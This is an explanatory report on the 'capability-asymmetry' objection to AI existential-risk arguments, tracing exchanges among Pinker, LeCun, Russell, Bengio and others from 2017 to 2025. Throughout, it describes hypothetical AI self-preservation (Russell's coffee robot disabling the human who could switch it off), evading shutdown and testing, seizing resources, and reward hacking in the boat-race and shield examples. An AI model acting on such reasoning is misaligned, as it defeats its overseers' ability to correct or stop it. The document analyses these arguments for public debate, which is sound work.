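# The capability-asymmetry charge in public AI risk debates, 2017–2025

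## What the charge says and which argument it attacks

Some researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to run its own affairs. In the usual version of the argument, people build a machine far more capable than themselves and give it a goal that leaves out something important, and the machine, without malice, pursues that goal at everyone's expense. Critics reply that this argument assumes either a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to grasp what people meant, or engineers brilliant enough to build the machine but too foolish to add safeguards.

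In this report, the capability-asymmetry charge is the objection that an AI risk argument assumes great ability where that would cause harm but little where it would prevent harm. Its best-known proponents are Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, has answered both.

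### The argument under attack

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes disasters that do enormous and lasting damage but leave the species alive. An objective is whatever people build or train a system to bring about, whether they wrote it down or the system learned it. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers or users want. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

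Now suppose people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer, and tell it nothing else. Russell defended this example in a conversation with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Curing cancer sounds like a fine goal, he said, and the trouble comes from its being the only one. In steps:

1. People build a system that plans, does science and acts in the world far better than any human team.
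2. Its objective is to cure cancer. Nobody has added that patients must consent, or that healthy people should stay healthy.
3. The system's intelligence does not mend the objective. Greater intelligence makes it better at finding cures and no more concerned about whatever the objective omits.
4. Some of the most effective plans are terrible. Inducing tumours in millions of people would give the system plenty of test subjects. Taking over laboratories and computing power would speed up the work, and so would making sure that nobody switches the system off halfway.
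5. No safeguard stops it. The builders failed to foresee the plan, or failed to test for it, or installed a restraint that the system can get round.
6. A system with that much power, that plan and no effective restraint causes a catastrophe, possibly an existential one.

Step 3 depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the thesis in 2012, used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which all have the same goal though some play far better than others. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how often capable systems would end up with dangerous goals, and forgetting this has caused a good deal of later confusion.

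Step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it buy research assistants and computers. The goal of doing nothing is an exception, and philosophers dispute particular subgoals (one argues that a system might avoid improving itself because its improved successor might have other goals). But the claim covers a wide range of goals, including the cancer machine's.

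People who make the argument treat the cancer machine as an exaggerated example of a subtler failure, though step 2 looks like the weak point to a newcomer because no sane person would write that objective. In the journal *Daedalus*, Russell traces the failure to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He argues that the model breaks down in real applications because people find it hard to specify objectives "completely and correctly". Bales et al. give two examples. One team wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points scored, and the system steered the boat in circles to keep collecting points. Another team trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places where there were no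 monsters. Neither team had written an absurd objective. The reward was wrong in the boat race, while the problem in the apple game was what the system learned from training.

On step 5, Bales and colleagues give three reasons why people might release a dangerous system. The first is that some developers will not take the danger seriously, and it is the only one that comes close to implying that anyone is foolish. The others are that competition between companies and between governments rewards haste, and that a system might behave well during development and badly afterwards.

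The argument also relies on the system having objectives, which the list takes for granted. Grace (2022) begins her outline in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with this premise. She notes that goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable and that training may produce them even where nobody intended it. Some critics deny that advanced AI must be goal-directed. Critics who make the capability-asymmetry charge instead accept, for the sake of argument, a powerful machine with an objective and dispute the steps that follow.

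### The machine version and the designer version

The idea of a machine that is both brilliant and obtuse was familiar before critics such as Pinker and LeCun took it up. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) named it and summarized it as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". For example, a machine ordered to make all people happy might carry out the order by surgically fixing a smile on every face. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described the paradox as many researchers' main reason for thinking that humanity might be in danger, and reviewed ways of dealing with it. The critics use the same combination of brilliance and obtuseness to argue against that danger.

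The machine version of the charge applies the asymmetry to the AI. It has three premises: overpowering humanity would take a deep knowledge of the world, including human beings; anything with that knowledge would know what people meant when they asked for a cure; and a system that knew what people meant would act accordingly. If all this is right, step 3 fails, because the system's intelligence does correct the objective, or at least lets the system interpret it as people intended. The argument depends most on the third premise. A defender of orthogonality can accept the first two and say that a system could know what somebody wants without being motivated by it. Pinker supports the third premise by treating the weighing of conflicting goals and the reading of a speaker's intentions as parts of intelligence.

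The designer version applies the asymmetry to the builders, and it attacks steps 2 and 5. On this view, creating a superintelligence would take extraordinary skill, and people with that skill would see the danger in a bare, open-ended objective. They would add other terms to it, test the system and keep some means of correcting it, and these precautions would work. This last premise is easy to overlook because the discussion is usually about stupidity, which explains only why somebody would leave a safeguard out, but a careful engineer can still install a safeguard that fails.

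Pinker made both versions of the charge in a single sentence of Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and called the scenarios "self-refuting". LeCun has focused on the designers. The two versions are logically independent. A critic could think engineers capable of a disastrous blunder but expect the machine to understand what they had meant, or could expect machines to take instructions too literally but trust the engineers to allow for it.

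The classic argument needs every one of its steps, so a critic can break it with either version of the charge, if that version is sound. This would defeat only the case for an accident, meaning a catastrophe that nobody wanted and that arose because somebody got an objective wrong. Even that case might survive in part. The machine version works best where a system has to interpret people's instructions, and it applies less well to the shield collector, which was not interpreting anybody's words. The designer version covers only competent and cautious builders.

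Neither version of the charge answers the worry about deliberate misuse. If a murderer asks a capable system to help him start a plague, his plan doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding him or on an engineer being foolish. A system that reads its user's intentions well would serve him better. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher, raised this point in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, where he worried about one person acting stupidly or greedily with AI and added that such a person would not need superintelligence. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument for existential risk, also accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. The charge is therefore an objection to one argument for worry, and even if it succeeds completely, it does not prove that AI is safe.

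### Contradiction, implausibility and equivocation

Critics who press the charge allege three different faults, often in the same breath, and each fault calls for a different answer.

The most serious accusation is contradiction, meaning that the risk argument describes something as impossible as a married bachelor. Pinker's "self-refuting" is an accusation of this kind, and so is his remark to Russell that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". If he is right, the scenario has zero probability, whatever the evidence about engineers or software. Such a strong claim is hard to prove, because the critic has to show that understanding people, or balancing their interests, is part of the definition of the ability that makes the machine dangerous. A defender needs only one coherent description of a system that has this ability without the restraint, however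 unlikely.

A weaker charge is that the combination is implausible, meaning that the two halves could occur together but almost certainly won't. LeCun's complaint that instrumental convergence would matter only in a "fantasy world" is best read this way, since brilliant people do sometimes make terrible mistakes. Answering it takes evidence about how often skilled teams have left out safeguards, how well their tests catch failures, and what capable systems do with poorly specified goals. A toy example isn't enough. The result will also be a matter of degree. Bales and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that an AI catastrophe before 2070 is more than 10 per cent likely. A good argument from implausibility would lower such an estimate, and people would then have to argue about how low is low enough to set the risk aside. Müller and Cannon hold that a very large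 possible loss justifies discussion even at a very small probability. Pinker thinks this reasoning would license worry about anything that is not logically impossible.

The remaining allegation is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within a single argument. Müller and Cannon reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but their reading gives "intelligence" a different sense in each. In the first it means general intelligence of the human sort, which includes reflecting on one's goals, and in the second it means only skill in pursuing goals already fixed. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. To answer the allegation, a defender of the argument has to restate it with one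 sense throughout and check whether the conclusion then follows. Bales et al. take a first step by suggesting the word "supercapability", meaning high ability at the various tasks that are useful for gaining power, with no claim about a unified general intelligence. It would remain to be shown that the restated premises are true. The two-premise summary also leaves out the builders, so it gives the designer version of the charge very little to attack.

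### The motte and the bailey

A motte-and-bailey doctrine combines a bold claim that its supporters want to hold with a modest claim that they can defend. Under pressure they retreat to the modest claim, and they return to the bold one once their critics have gone. The pattern is related to equivocation and can spread over a whole controversy. Shackel (2005), a philosopher criticising postmodernist writers, named it in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* and described it as "systematic vacillation" between the two claims. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land inside a ditch, where people wanted to live but which they could defend only against light attack, and the motte was a dank stone tower on a mound that was very hard to capture.

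In AI risk debates, the bold claim is that an all-powerful machine may destroy humanity. The modest one is that a program with a badly written goal will do things its programmers did not want, as the boat in the racing game did. Few people dispute the modest claim, which does not by itself imply a danger to anyone's life. The accusation would be that a speaker frightens an audience with the all-powerful machine but, when asked why something so brilliant would make such a crude mistake, gives examples of ordinary bad programs. This would also explain the asymmetry, since the brilliance comes from the bold claim and the crude mistake from the modest one.

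A speaker can hold both the modest claim and the bold one without earning the charge. Someone who says that badly specified goals are common now, and then argues that the same failure would persist in much more powerful systems, has given an argument connecting the two claims, and the critic should test that argument. The charge is fair only when the same speaker makes both claims and treats evidence for the modest one as if it established the bold one. If one researcher makes the modest claim and another makes the bold one, neither has retreated from the bold claim to the modest one.

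The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, also accuses advocates of AI safety of a motte-and-bailey, though over a different pair of claims. The motte is that a highly intelligent system could in theory have almost any motivation. The baileys are that unfriendly AI is a substantial danger in practice and, more strongly, that it is nearly certain. The author ran a small poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, and 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the results show little except that wording matters. The author doubts that the founding papers were meant to mislead anyone. This is a milder diagnosis than Shackel's, which described dishonest devices, and it fits a dispute in which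 people have often moved from "possible" to "likely" without noticing.

### The main exchanges by date

- 2017: Russell, in *Vanity Fair*, attacks LeCun's view that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves.
- 2018: Pinker publishes both versions of the charge in *Enlightenment Now* and *Popular Science*.
- 2019: LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador debate Russell and Bengio in a public online thread.
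- 15 June 2020: The Future of Life Institute releases the conversation between Pinker and Russell.
- 2021: Müller and Cannon publish their equivocation objection in the philosophy journal *Ratio*.
- June 2023: Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark face LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the Munk Debate in Toronto.
- 2022–2025: Later disputants argue over what language models that follow instructions mean for the charge.

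## Would an intelligent machine misunderstand its instructions? Pinker and Russell, 2018–2020

Pinker directed the machine version of the charge at stories in which a machine follows its instructions with disastrous results. A machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a steady level floods a town. Another, told to make people happy, puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip or, having learned about happiness from photographs of smiles, covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In the Popular Science extract from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker objected that such a machine would be brilliant enough to transmute elements, "yet so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He compared it to the robot in the television comedy *Get Smart*, which responds to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp with a pistol.

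He made the point more plainly in *Steven Pinker*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from soon after the book came out. He argued that a machine clever enough to cure cancer could hardly fail to see that people do not want a cure that kills everyone, and that a self-driving car told to take the shortest route to the airport will not plough through pedestrians and fences. Pinker called the single-minded pursuit of a goal "artificial stupidity". His essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the passage from the book almost word for word. Both call the machine "imbecilic", but the essay calls its designers "idiotic" where the book had "moronic".

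In each of these versions, the machine fails because it blunders or cannot work out what people meant. But Russell and most others who defend the risk argument do not think the machine would misunderstand anything.

### The smiley faces and the dopamine drip

Bill Hibbard made the same objection in 2006, before Pinker's book, against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had imagined training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then using it to define a superintelligence's goal. The network might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human, and a powerful enough machine would then fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one.

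Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, developed this into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is a machine whose programmers want it to make people happy, and it decides to force them all onto a dopamine drip. Loosemore asked his readers to imagine the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that it has gone wrong here, and that they never intended this. The catastrophe happens only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

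Loosemore thought that no intelligent machine could give that reply, because it would know that it was fallible. It would know that its abstract concepts were imprecise, that its probabilities contained errors, and that its conclusions might depend on where it had cut a search short. A machine that knew this and still treated its conclusion about happiness as beyond question would be contradicting itself. Loosemore called the assumption that a machine would treat its conclusions this way the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He predicted that a machine with this defect would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many soft constraints at once, as he believed human brains do, and that the new design would be safe.

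In an online discussion of the paper, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one commenter replied that a machine could be humble about its beliefs without being humble about its goal, because a goal isn't a belief. If the programmers told it to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a pattern in some training data, their later protests would show only that they now wished they had chosen another goal, not that the machine had got this one wrong. Loosemore reported in the same discussion that Steve Omohundro, who had argued that machines with very different goals would all try to acquire resources, had readily agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI he wrote about. If so, Omohundro's concession was about how some researchers pictured the machine, and it doesn't affect the distinction between a goal and a belief.

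Who is right depends on the machine's objective. If the objective is to do whatever the programmers meant by "make people happy", the machine has to form a belief about what they meant. Loosemore's argument then works, because that belief can be false and the programmers' protest is excellent evidence that it is. If the objective is a fixed pattern of brain chemistry, the protest is evidence only about the programmers. The prediction that the machine would repair itself also assumes the first kind of objective. With the second kind, a machine that discovered it was overconfident could check more carefully whether the drip produced the right chemistry, but it would have no reason to pursue what the programmers wanted instead.

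One proposed safeguard is to have the machine check with its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky thought this was a very good idea, but he warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found the warning odd, because a machine that must ask before it acts cannot rewire people before asking them. He is right about a strict rule against acting without approval, but Yudkowsky was worried about a design in which approval is a score for the machine to raise. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the problem with an imaginary device that steers events towards whatever future its user specifies and has a button for the user to press if he regrets the result. The device avoids futures in which anyone presses the button, so a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach it.

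### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The three premises of the machine version are not equally strong. A machine would very plausibly need to understand people to defeat them, if "defeat" means outmanoeuvring opponents who are trying to switch it off, because it would have to foresee what they would try. Other kinds of harm require less understanding. Russell pointed out in the Future of Life Institute conversation that the algorithms which choose what people see on social media do not know that human beings exist, yet learn to manipulate them. Pinker's own theory of intelligence raises another difficulty. He regards intelligence as a collection of devices for particular domains, and he describes existing AI programs as idiot savants, good at one thing and helpless elsewhere. On that view, a machine could know a great deal about chemistry and very little about people. Pinker would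 no doubt answer that such a machine could not take over the world. He may be right, but then the machine would be harmless because its abilities are narrow, not because the idea of it is contradictory.

Most defenders of the risk argument accept that a superintelligence would know what its instructions meant, perhaps better than the people who gave them. But they argue that developers have to give the system its objective while it is still too weak to understand human wishes. By the time it understands them perfectly, it may have other aims, and developers can't consult the finished superintelligence while building its early version. A later essay, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, partly agrees with the critics. Neural networks improve at a fairly predictable pace, so developers could pause training once a system understood human values reasonably well but was not yet superhuman,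 and use that understanding to align it. The essay expresses doubt that progress would stay so smooth once a system began to direct its own learning, so the pause would have to come before then.

By far the weakest claim is that a machine that knew what people meant would act accordingly. The standard reply is that the machine knows but doesn't care. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* gives the example of an AI asked to filter out spam, which finds that killing everyone would achieve this. The AI might fully understand that the request came with an unspoken condition, but it would have no motive to respect that condition, because its motivation is its actual programming rather than what its programming should have been.

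People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, an introduction for general readers, uses this example to show that one can understand the purpose behind one's own design without being motivated by it. The example does establish that this is possible, but it is a poor guide to how likely it is with AI. Evolution has no intentions and could not intervene when people started using contraception, whereas developers can test a system and retrain it.

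The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes a similar reply about systems that learn from training, where nobody writes down the objective. Such a system might well contain a concept of goodness, even a sound one. Its developers would then need to make it pursue that concept over all the others it had learned, and according to the website, nobody knows how to do this.

The reply that the machine knows but doesn't care is enough to defeat the accusation of contradiction, because a machine could coherently understand people thoroughly and still be dangerous to them. The reply doesn't show that anybody will build such a machine. A critic can say that developers will give machines the objective of doing what people mean, and that in those machines understanding will lead to obedience. Defenders of the risk argument answer that they would welcome this, and that giving a machine this objective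 is the problem they are asking people to work on. At this point both sides accept that the machine is intelligent and disagree about whether its builders have the skill to make it care, which is a question for the designer version of the charge.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines that are uncertain about the human preferences they are there to satisfy, according to Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, which summarises the book. Such a machine would treat "cure cancer" as evidence of what people want, not as a complete statement of it, so it would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic. Pinker and Russell therefore want much the same machine, but Pinker thinks anything intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be like this, whereas Russell thinks researchers will have to abandon the standard model to get it. Russell admits that his design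 could fail, because human preferences change and a machine might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### Brakes, rankings and the colour of the sky

In a June 2020 conversation with Russell, Pinker accused the risk scenarios of assuming "idiocy" in both the designers, who hand over the planet's infrastructure without a test, and the machine, which pursues its one goal regardless of what else happens. He said that even stupid artefacts are better than this, since car makers want speed but also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He also cited Russell's own earlier remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is simply what building bridges means, and argued that AI that avoids such idiocies is likewise just AI.

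Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. Under that definition intelligent machines pose no danger, but nobody knows how to build one. Researchers know how to build the optimiser of the standard model. Similarly, a bridge that collapses may not deserve to be called a bridge, but people on it still fall into the river.

He also accused Pinker of attacking a series of straw men. He said Bostrom uses the paperclip story to show how badly an innocuous goal can turn out, and does not consider it one of the likelier ends for humanity. The online essay *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* had already made the straw-man complaint about *Enlightenment Now*, and said the chapter took at least two quotations completely out of context. Pinker replied that he had taken the cancer machine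 from Russell's own book. This is a fair reply as far as the example goes, but Russell had not offered it as a forecast. One reader of Loosemore's paper had explained the difference when criticising his treatment of Yudkowsky. The reader argued that engineers can probably guard against any particular disaster once someone has described it, and that the worry is that there will be too many to think of them all in advance.

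Pinker then granted that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, while insisting that it would not be intelligent. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any number of them amounts to one ranking of possible futures. A little algebra shows what he meant. In the simplest case the designers list *n* things they care about and give each a weight. The machine then scores a possible future *f* as

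V(f) = w₁g₁(f) + w₂g₂(f) + … + wₙgₙ(f)

where each *g* measures how well that future does on one item and each *w* is the weight of the item. The scores put all futures in order, and the machine tries to bring about the one at the top. A machine with one goal does exactly the same with a shorter formula. Now let h(f) be something that people value and the designers forgot. It has no effect on the score, so the machine will sacrifice any amount of *h* for the slightest gain in *V*. Pinker's car will do as an example. If the designers leave quietness off their list, and a louder engine is even slightly faster, the best car by their formula is deafening.

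Russell said that under fairly general conditions an optimiser will push quantities left out of its objective to extreme values. This happens only if the machine has some power over the omitted quantity and that quantity trades off against something in the objective.

Russell's example of a forgotten preference was the colour of the sky. People have drawn up long lists of human values, but these contain things people argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They leave out the colour of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, though a great many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell said that designers could put a thousand terms in the objective and there would probably be another million that had never occurred to them.

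This answers the example of cars with brakes, since brakes are a requirement that somebody thought of. It is less effective against the claim that an intelligent machine would understand us. Russell has to concede that a superintelligence could predict that people would hate a striped sky, and argue that the prediction would make no difference unless their distress lowered the machine's score. The sky example therefore depends, like the spam filter, on the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it. Adding "don't upset anyone" to the list would not be enough either, because a machine might comply by sedating everyone.

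Russell defended such counterexamples as ordinary philosophy, noting that nobody took G. E. Moore for a naive idiot when he objected to the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. Pinker asked whether AI researchers really needed a warning against building an all-powerful machine with the sole aim of maximising happiness. Russell answered that if Pinker thought specifying the goal was easy, he could write it out in his next paper and let others look for flaws.

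Pinker did not take up the offer, but he later contrasted machines that optimise over possible futures by any available means with tools that solve specific problems. This was the better reply. Russell's argument about rankings describes what would follow if people built an optimiser with an open-ended objective and wide powers, but it gives them no reason to build one. A program that ranks routes to the airport and can only display them on a screen has no means of changing the colour of the sky.

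### Can a machine with one goal be intelligent?

Pinker's view that a single-goal optimiser must be unintelligent is hard to reconcile with his view that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Early in the conversation he said that what you want and how to get it are "logically independent questions", a point he credited to David Hume. Later he called the orthogonality thesis just a fancy name for Hume's distinction. He needs the distinction to reject another scare story, in which any sufficiently intelligent machine will seek power. In the book and the later essay, he answers that being smart is not the same as wanting something. A highly intelligent robot could be like the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. But if intelligence doesn't restrict what a machine wants, it can hardly require the machine to want more than one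 thing.

He once gave the alignment researchers' diagnosis himself, when discussing algorithms that reproduce past discrimination against women and minorities. If the aim is to correct that discrimination, he said, such a system's problem is "the wrong goal" rather than too little intelligence. Defenders of the cancer example say the cancer machine has the same problem.

Pinker's position can be read as consistent if intelligence leaves a system's ultimate purpose open but includes the skill of balancing the requirements that go with it. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer is asking for living patients, so a machine that kills the patients has failed at its task, which is a sign of low ability. We judge doctors and taxi drivers the same way. This reading is coherent, but it assumes that people's unspoken wishes are part of the machine's task. If the machine got its objective from a formula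 or training process that left those wishes out, killing the patients is not a failure at that objective.

A more charitable reading turns the claim into a prediction. Pinker says that engineers develop AI in small steps, design it to meet many conditions and keep adjusting it. Machines that can do much in the world will therefore have had long practice at meeting several demands at once and at making sense of loosely worded requests. The single-minded ones will be clumsy, and nobody will want them. Goals and intelligence would then be independent in logic while a broad competence and a decent respect for instructions went together in practice, in the machines that people chose to build. This may well be true, and Russell's ranking argument does not refute it. But it is a claim about what engineers and their machines will be like, so evidence could count against it, and Pinker would have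 to give up calling the scenarios self-refuting. (He was still arguing about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.)

Pinker gave Russell another argument linking intelligence to good conduct. Reason alone does not supply moral goals, he said, but little more is needed to get from reason to morality. If my interests depend on how others treat me, he argued, I have to persuade them to treat me well, and I can't persuade them that only my interests count just because I am me. I therefore have to accept something like the Golden Rule. This has considerable merit as an account of how reasoning creatures come to treat each other decently, but it assumes an agent that needs other people's cooperation. The dispute is only about machines that could overpower everyone, and such a machine would not need cooperation.

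### Testing, and how worried Russell was

Pinker finally argued that engineers would test any system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell called this "pretty optimistic" for a machine more powerful than the whole human race, because tests of even ordinary products often miss faults. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetical examples and still sold it with a fault that made some division results wrong (Russell said multiplication). Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. But a chip is an easy case, because its specification covers only what happens inside it. For a powerful AI, someone would have to show that the machine and the world together would develop in ways people were happy with. Russell said control theorists can prove things of this kind only for a few simple systems.

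The Pentium shows that a fault can slip through a great many tests, but it is a weaker example of a fault that nobody could correct afterwards, which the existential argument needs. But the machine version of the charge makes testing look less reliable, because a machine that understands people as well as Pinker supposes may also understand that they are testing it. The Conversation draws this conclusion about its murderous spam filter, which would have reason to behave well and reassure people while it was too weak to resist being switched off. Pinker also replied to Russell that the complexities that make failures hard to foresee would make superintelligence hard to build. Russell cited Facebook's former practice of optimising for clicks as a case of competent engineers choosing the wrong objective.

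Still, he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected some early warnings. If people then couldn't work out how to prevent the danger, he thought they would probably either put strong restrictions on further development or find a way to make the technology provably safe. He also expected superintelligence to arrive later than most experts did, and was reasonably confident only that it would come by the end of the century.

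This was a considerable concession to Pinker, whose readers might have assumed his opponents thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome. Pinker also conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers and that they did need warning about super-optimisers. The two men still disagreed, mainly about whether the warnings deserved the attention they received. Russell thought his optimism depended on such warnings, because safety engineering consists of people pointing out how a design could fail. He compared the alternative to the party committee at Chernobyl that kept insisting nothing was wrong. Pinker feared that clever people were spending their time on exotic scenarios when they could have been working on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He ended by agreeing with most of Russell's assessment of AI, though he still saw no use for the word "existential"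 in ordinary discussions of safety.

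## Would competent engineers leave out the safeguards? LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador, 2019

Yann LeCun made the designer version of the charge about two years before Pinker's book appeared. In a February 2016 Facebook post that he marked as not really serious, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off, and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, objected that LeCun was answering a fear of malevolent machines, which nobody he knew had. City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes a shorter version of LeCun's point from an online question session. He said that people clever enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be "stupid enough to give them infinite power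 to destroy humanity", but added that he was not calling it impossible.

LeCun's public quarrel with Russell began over a different question, whether machines would try to preserve themselves. LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenarios, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, the desire for power or self-preservation. In a *Vanity Fair* article about Elon Musk and AI, which Fortune (2017) recommended in March, Russell told Maureen Dowd that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false". He said a machine has a reason to keep itself in existence even if nobody programs one into it, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms, and LeCun thought Russell was calling him stupid. A few days later, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos,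 2017) reported LeCun's view that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence.

### Horns, elephants and the urge to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Intelligence by itself, they wrote, doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but the females don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but it didn't produce AI, so they concluded that AI has no such instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for it.

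This is a good answer to the film. Evolution produced a survival instinct, but that does not show that nothing else could produce similar behaviour, and LeCun and Zador left out Russell's argument that a machine might protect itself as a means to some other end. Their premise that intelligence can serve any goal is the orthogonality thesis, which Russell also accepts. They also mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Because smoking is harmful, the second half of that law would give a powerful robot grounds for confiscating everyone's cigarettes.

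### Fetching the coffee

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds supplied the missing argument. He wrote that a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would stop it making money. Russell supported him with a toy example. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, including Russell's example.

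Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with known probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. The optimal solution is the plan with the highest expected reward. The robot in the example gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of the robot being switched off. The robot needs no hatred, love of power or survival instinct to press it. He said nobody could get round this, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

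Russell's proof can be illustrated with numbers, though these are not his own. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.05 chance that the human switches it off before it gets back. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it first presses the button that disables the human, it is sure to get the coffee and its expected reward is 1, so it presses the button. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million, because pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward.

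This refutes the claim that a machine can have a reason to protect itself only if somebody builds one in, but it doesn't establish what Russell told *Vanity Fair*, that "any goal whatsoever" would give a machine such a reason. The model assumes that the robot has information about the switch, has a way of dealing with the human, and incurs no penalty for using it. An ordinary chess program has a goal but no information about switches, so its goal gives it no reason to protect itself.

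### LeCun's five answers

Bengio asked LeCun for his response to Russell. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its instinct for self-preservation disappears and people can turn it off.
2. Someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguard terms.
3. Someone would have to be "rather incompetent" not to provide a way of adding terms later, in case the machine behaved badly in a way nobody had foreseen. Education and law do this for people.
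4. Physics limits even the cleverest machine, whose size and needs expose it to physical attack. A virus is much less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine with similar computing resources and the sole purpose of neutralising the first would win every time.

LeCun gave what is still the clearest statement of the charge as it applies to AI designers. He said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were skilled enough to create superintelligence yet "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards".

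LeCun understood the argument. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of value misalignment. He said that if people give a powerful machine an objective without constraints, such as a rule against killing, it will do damaging things to achieve it. Russell would agree with all of this, but LeCun did not believe that engineers would leave out the constraints.

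His case against Russell rests mainly on the safeguard terms and the means of adding more. (The vulnerability of machines and the power of a guardian machine are claims about what AI could do, whoever designed it.) It has three premises:

- Competent designers can tell in advance which objectives would be dangerous.
- The safeguards are simple terms that designers can write into the objective.
- If designers get something wrong, they will find out and correct it before the damage is irreparable.

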